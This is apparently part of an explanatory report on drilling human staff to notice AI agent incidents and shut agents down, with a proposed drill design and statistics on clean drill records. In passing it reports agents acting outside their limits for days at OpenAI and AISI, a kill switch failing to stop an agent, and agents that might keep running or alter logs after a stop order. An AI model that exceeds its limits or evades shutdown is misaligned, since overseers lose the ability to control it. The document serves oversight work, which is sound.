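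Governments have also used tabletop exercises. In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to work through an incident involving an AI system. SecurityWeek reports that the aims included finding ways to share information and assessing the participants' response procedures. An exercise like this can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to raise the alarm, but not how long either would take to notice a problem.

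*Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in which 14 cybersecurity executives faced an imaginary enemy using AI to launch attacks that changed too quickly for people to respond. The US Army wanted ideas for AI tools to defend its networks, so the exercise was more about reducing the need for human responders than about training them.

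Official advice has begun to include drills. On 16 October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and NIST, the US standards institute, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies suggest several ways to build readiness, including drills, severity scores and outside auditors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should confirm that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

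A stand-down drill tests whether an organisation can shut down its AI agents. As Homeland Security News Wire defines it, the organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause its testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The organisation should run the drill while agents are working as a team, since one agent may keep going after another has stopped.

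But whoever runs a stand-down drill has already decided to stop the agents, so the drill doesn't test whether staff would make that decision themselves. A company could pass the drill every week and still have staff who would have let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June. The table shows which parts of an intervention each kind of exercise covers. It includes the reliance drill, in which an investigator plants an error in an AI system's advice.

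| Exercise | What people practise | Tests the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise, such as CISA's | Understanding and deciding, through discussion | No |
| Reliance drill | Noticing bad advice during normal work | No |
| Stand-down drill | Very little, because someone has already ordered the stop | Yes |
| Unannounced drill with a working shutdown | Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting | Yes |

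### What carries over from aviation

Much of what researchers have learned from pilots concerns people more than aircraft, so it should apply to AI oversight too. An engineer who knows that a drill will start at ten o'clock doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, and neither does a pilot who knows which engine will fail. Junior staff may also hesitate to challenge a senior colleague who thinks the agents are fine. These inferences from other fields are reasonable, but they don't replace measurements of how well people oversee AI systems.

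AI overseers are in some ways easier to train than pilots. They work at screens, so a drill can use the same alerts, messages and controls as a real incident and doesn't have to imitate physical conditions such as the shaking of a stalled aircraft. Companies also keep detailed records of what their agents did. After the July incident, OpenAI fed some of these records to an automated reviewer and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Trainers could show people similar records and ask when they would stop the run.

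However, a replayed incident doesn't respond to what the trainee does. A live agent would, but it may not repeat the failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Trainers may therefore have to script a particular failure if they want trainees to face it.

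Trainers also have few real failures to work from. Aviation investigators could study 97 runway overruns that followed a single kind of decision. The public record of AI incidents contains about 30 accounts from the four companies, or more than 80 by the TechRadar author's count, and they differ widely. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for a common international record of failures and near misses. The US agencies ask companies to share these voluntarily. Even a complete record would leave out failures that haven't happened yet, so overseers would still need the general problem-solving practice that Bainbridge recommended.

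A pilot can fly the same type of aircraft for years, but an AI company may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in different ways. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Overseers' training could also fall out of date, and it could become negative training if they learn to look for one model's telltale signs and its successor doesn't show them.

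Other parts of the response should last longer, such as knowing who may order a stop, how to reach that person at night, and how to confirm that every agent has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that a new model, an added tool or a wider permission should each trigger a fresh assessment. A company that followed this advice would hold some drills when the system changes, and others often enough to keep people from forgetting what they learned.

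Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. Booz Allen, a consulting company, tested AI models on a laboratory copy of a factory's computer systems. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaching the outer network to acting inside the zone that controls the machinery, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). A team that needed an hour for containment, as AISI did, would have been about 44 minutes too late. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports similar warnings from participants at a NIST workshop.

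Practice can shorten a response, but it can't make people fast enough for every failure. Designers have to handle the fastest failures with preset limits or an automatic safe state. Booz Allen's models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened. OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends a test if the person on call doesn't answer an alert quickly.

Yet the incidents at OpenAI and AISI lasted long enough for people to step in, had they recognised what was happening. Agents acted outside their limits for up to three days at AISI and, on and off, for weeks at OpenAI. Rehearsal can help more in slow incidents like these, where most of the delay comes from the time people take to notice a problem, pass on information and decide what to do.

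### A workable drill

Suppose a company uses AI agents to maintain its software and has a few staff on call to supervise them. It could rehearse an intervention like this:

1. A small exercise team builds an isolated copy of the agents' workspace, with invented data and no connection to the outside world. Its alerts go to the on-call staff through the usual channels.
2. The team scripts an incident that the staff haven't seen before, such as an agent asking another for a password it shouldn't have. In some sessions the strange activity turns out to be harmless.
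3. The incident starts without warning at some point during the month. Staff have agreed to take part in drills but don't know when one will happen.
4. Staff investigate and use the normal stop controls, which in this case act on the copy. Someone else watches the real agents, and a controller can end the drill at once if a real emergency occurs or someone is about to contact an outsider.
5. Afterwards, everyone goes through the logs together. The staff then try a variation of the same incident while the lessons are fresh.

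The varied, unannounced faults in this design come from the experiments with pilots, and the monthly schedule comes from the trial of nurses practising CPR. The design is still a proposal, and a company that adopted it would need to check whether its overseers got better at handling incidents they hadn't practised.

The exercise team should record when each step happens, counting from the first sign that staff could have seen. The figures below are invented.

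| Event | Minutes after the first sign |
|---|---|
| Someone reports the activity | 40 |
| Staff correctly explain what is happening | 65 |
| A person with the authority orders a stop | 80 |
| Staff send the stop command | 85 |
| Independent logs confirm that every agent has stopped | 105 |

If the company's safety plan assumes a stop within 60 minutes, this team stopped the system 45 minutes too late. An instant, perfectly reliable off switch would have saved only the 25 minutes after the order, leaving the team 20 minutes late. The company would gain more from helping staff notice the problem sooner, through practice or better alerts.

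The last event matters because staff may believe that an agent has stopped when it hasn't. The team should take its evidence from logs that the agents can't alter. It should report the slowest response as well as the average, because the average can look good even if one stop in ten takes three hours.

Drill sessions in which the agents do nothing harmful show how often staff stop them needlessly. Without these sessions, a team that shut everything down at the first odd message would get a perfect score, just as an airport screener who flagged every bag would catch every weapon. Any rule that protects people who stop a real system in good faith should also cover drills.

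The company could extend the drill by having staff do the agents' essential work by hand for a few hours. An overseer may be reluctant to stop a system if nobody knows how to manage without it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the team completes 12 drills in a year that each require it to stop the agents, and it does so in time in all 12. These successes are weaker evidence that the overseers are reliable than they seem.

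If the team fails a drill with probability p, its chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call the result an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were higher, this many drills in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The shortcut of 3 ÷ n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, but it gives too high a limit when there are only a few drills.

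| Drills passed in a row | Time needed at one a month | Failure rate could be as high as | Shortcut (3 ÷ n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 63% | 100% |
| 12 | 1 year | 22% | 25% |
| 60 | 5 years | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 25 years | 1.0% | 1% |

A team that passes all 12 monthly drills in a year might still fail more than one time in five. A team that fails one drill in ten has a 28% chance of passing all 12. Supporting a claim that the team fails at most 1% of the time would take about 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years of monthly practice.

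The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same and that each drill is an independent test. If the company replaces its model every three months, only three drills a year may involve the current one, and after three clean drills the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. The limit also applies only to incidents like those in the drills. If staff can usually guess when a drill is coming, their record shows only how well they handle incidents they expect.

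Drills are much better at exposing serious weaknesses than at proving that failures are rare. A team that fails a quarter of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in 12 drills. Response times provide more information than pass or fail results alone. A team that always finishes 30 minutes before the deadline deserves more confidence than one that always finishes with a minute to spare, even though both pass every drill.

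An off switch is easier to test often. A company could automate its stand-down drills and run 300 in a few days, varying the number of agents, their tasks and how far along they are, because repeating an identical test may reveal little more than running it once. If every varied test succeeded, the company could reasonably claim that the switch fails less than about 1% of the time under those conditions. The drills would not support the same claim about the people who have to decide to use the switch.

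Companies could gather evidence about human overseers faster by pooling their results. If 25 companies each ran 12 comparable drills a year, they would have 300 results after one year. Even if every drill succeeded, though, the 1% limit would apply only to the average failure rate across the companies. If overseers at one company failed 22% of the time and those at the other 24 never failed, the average would still be below 1%.
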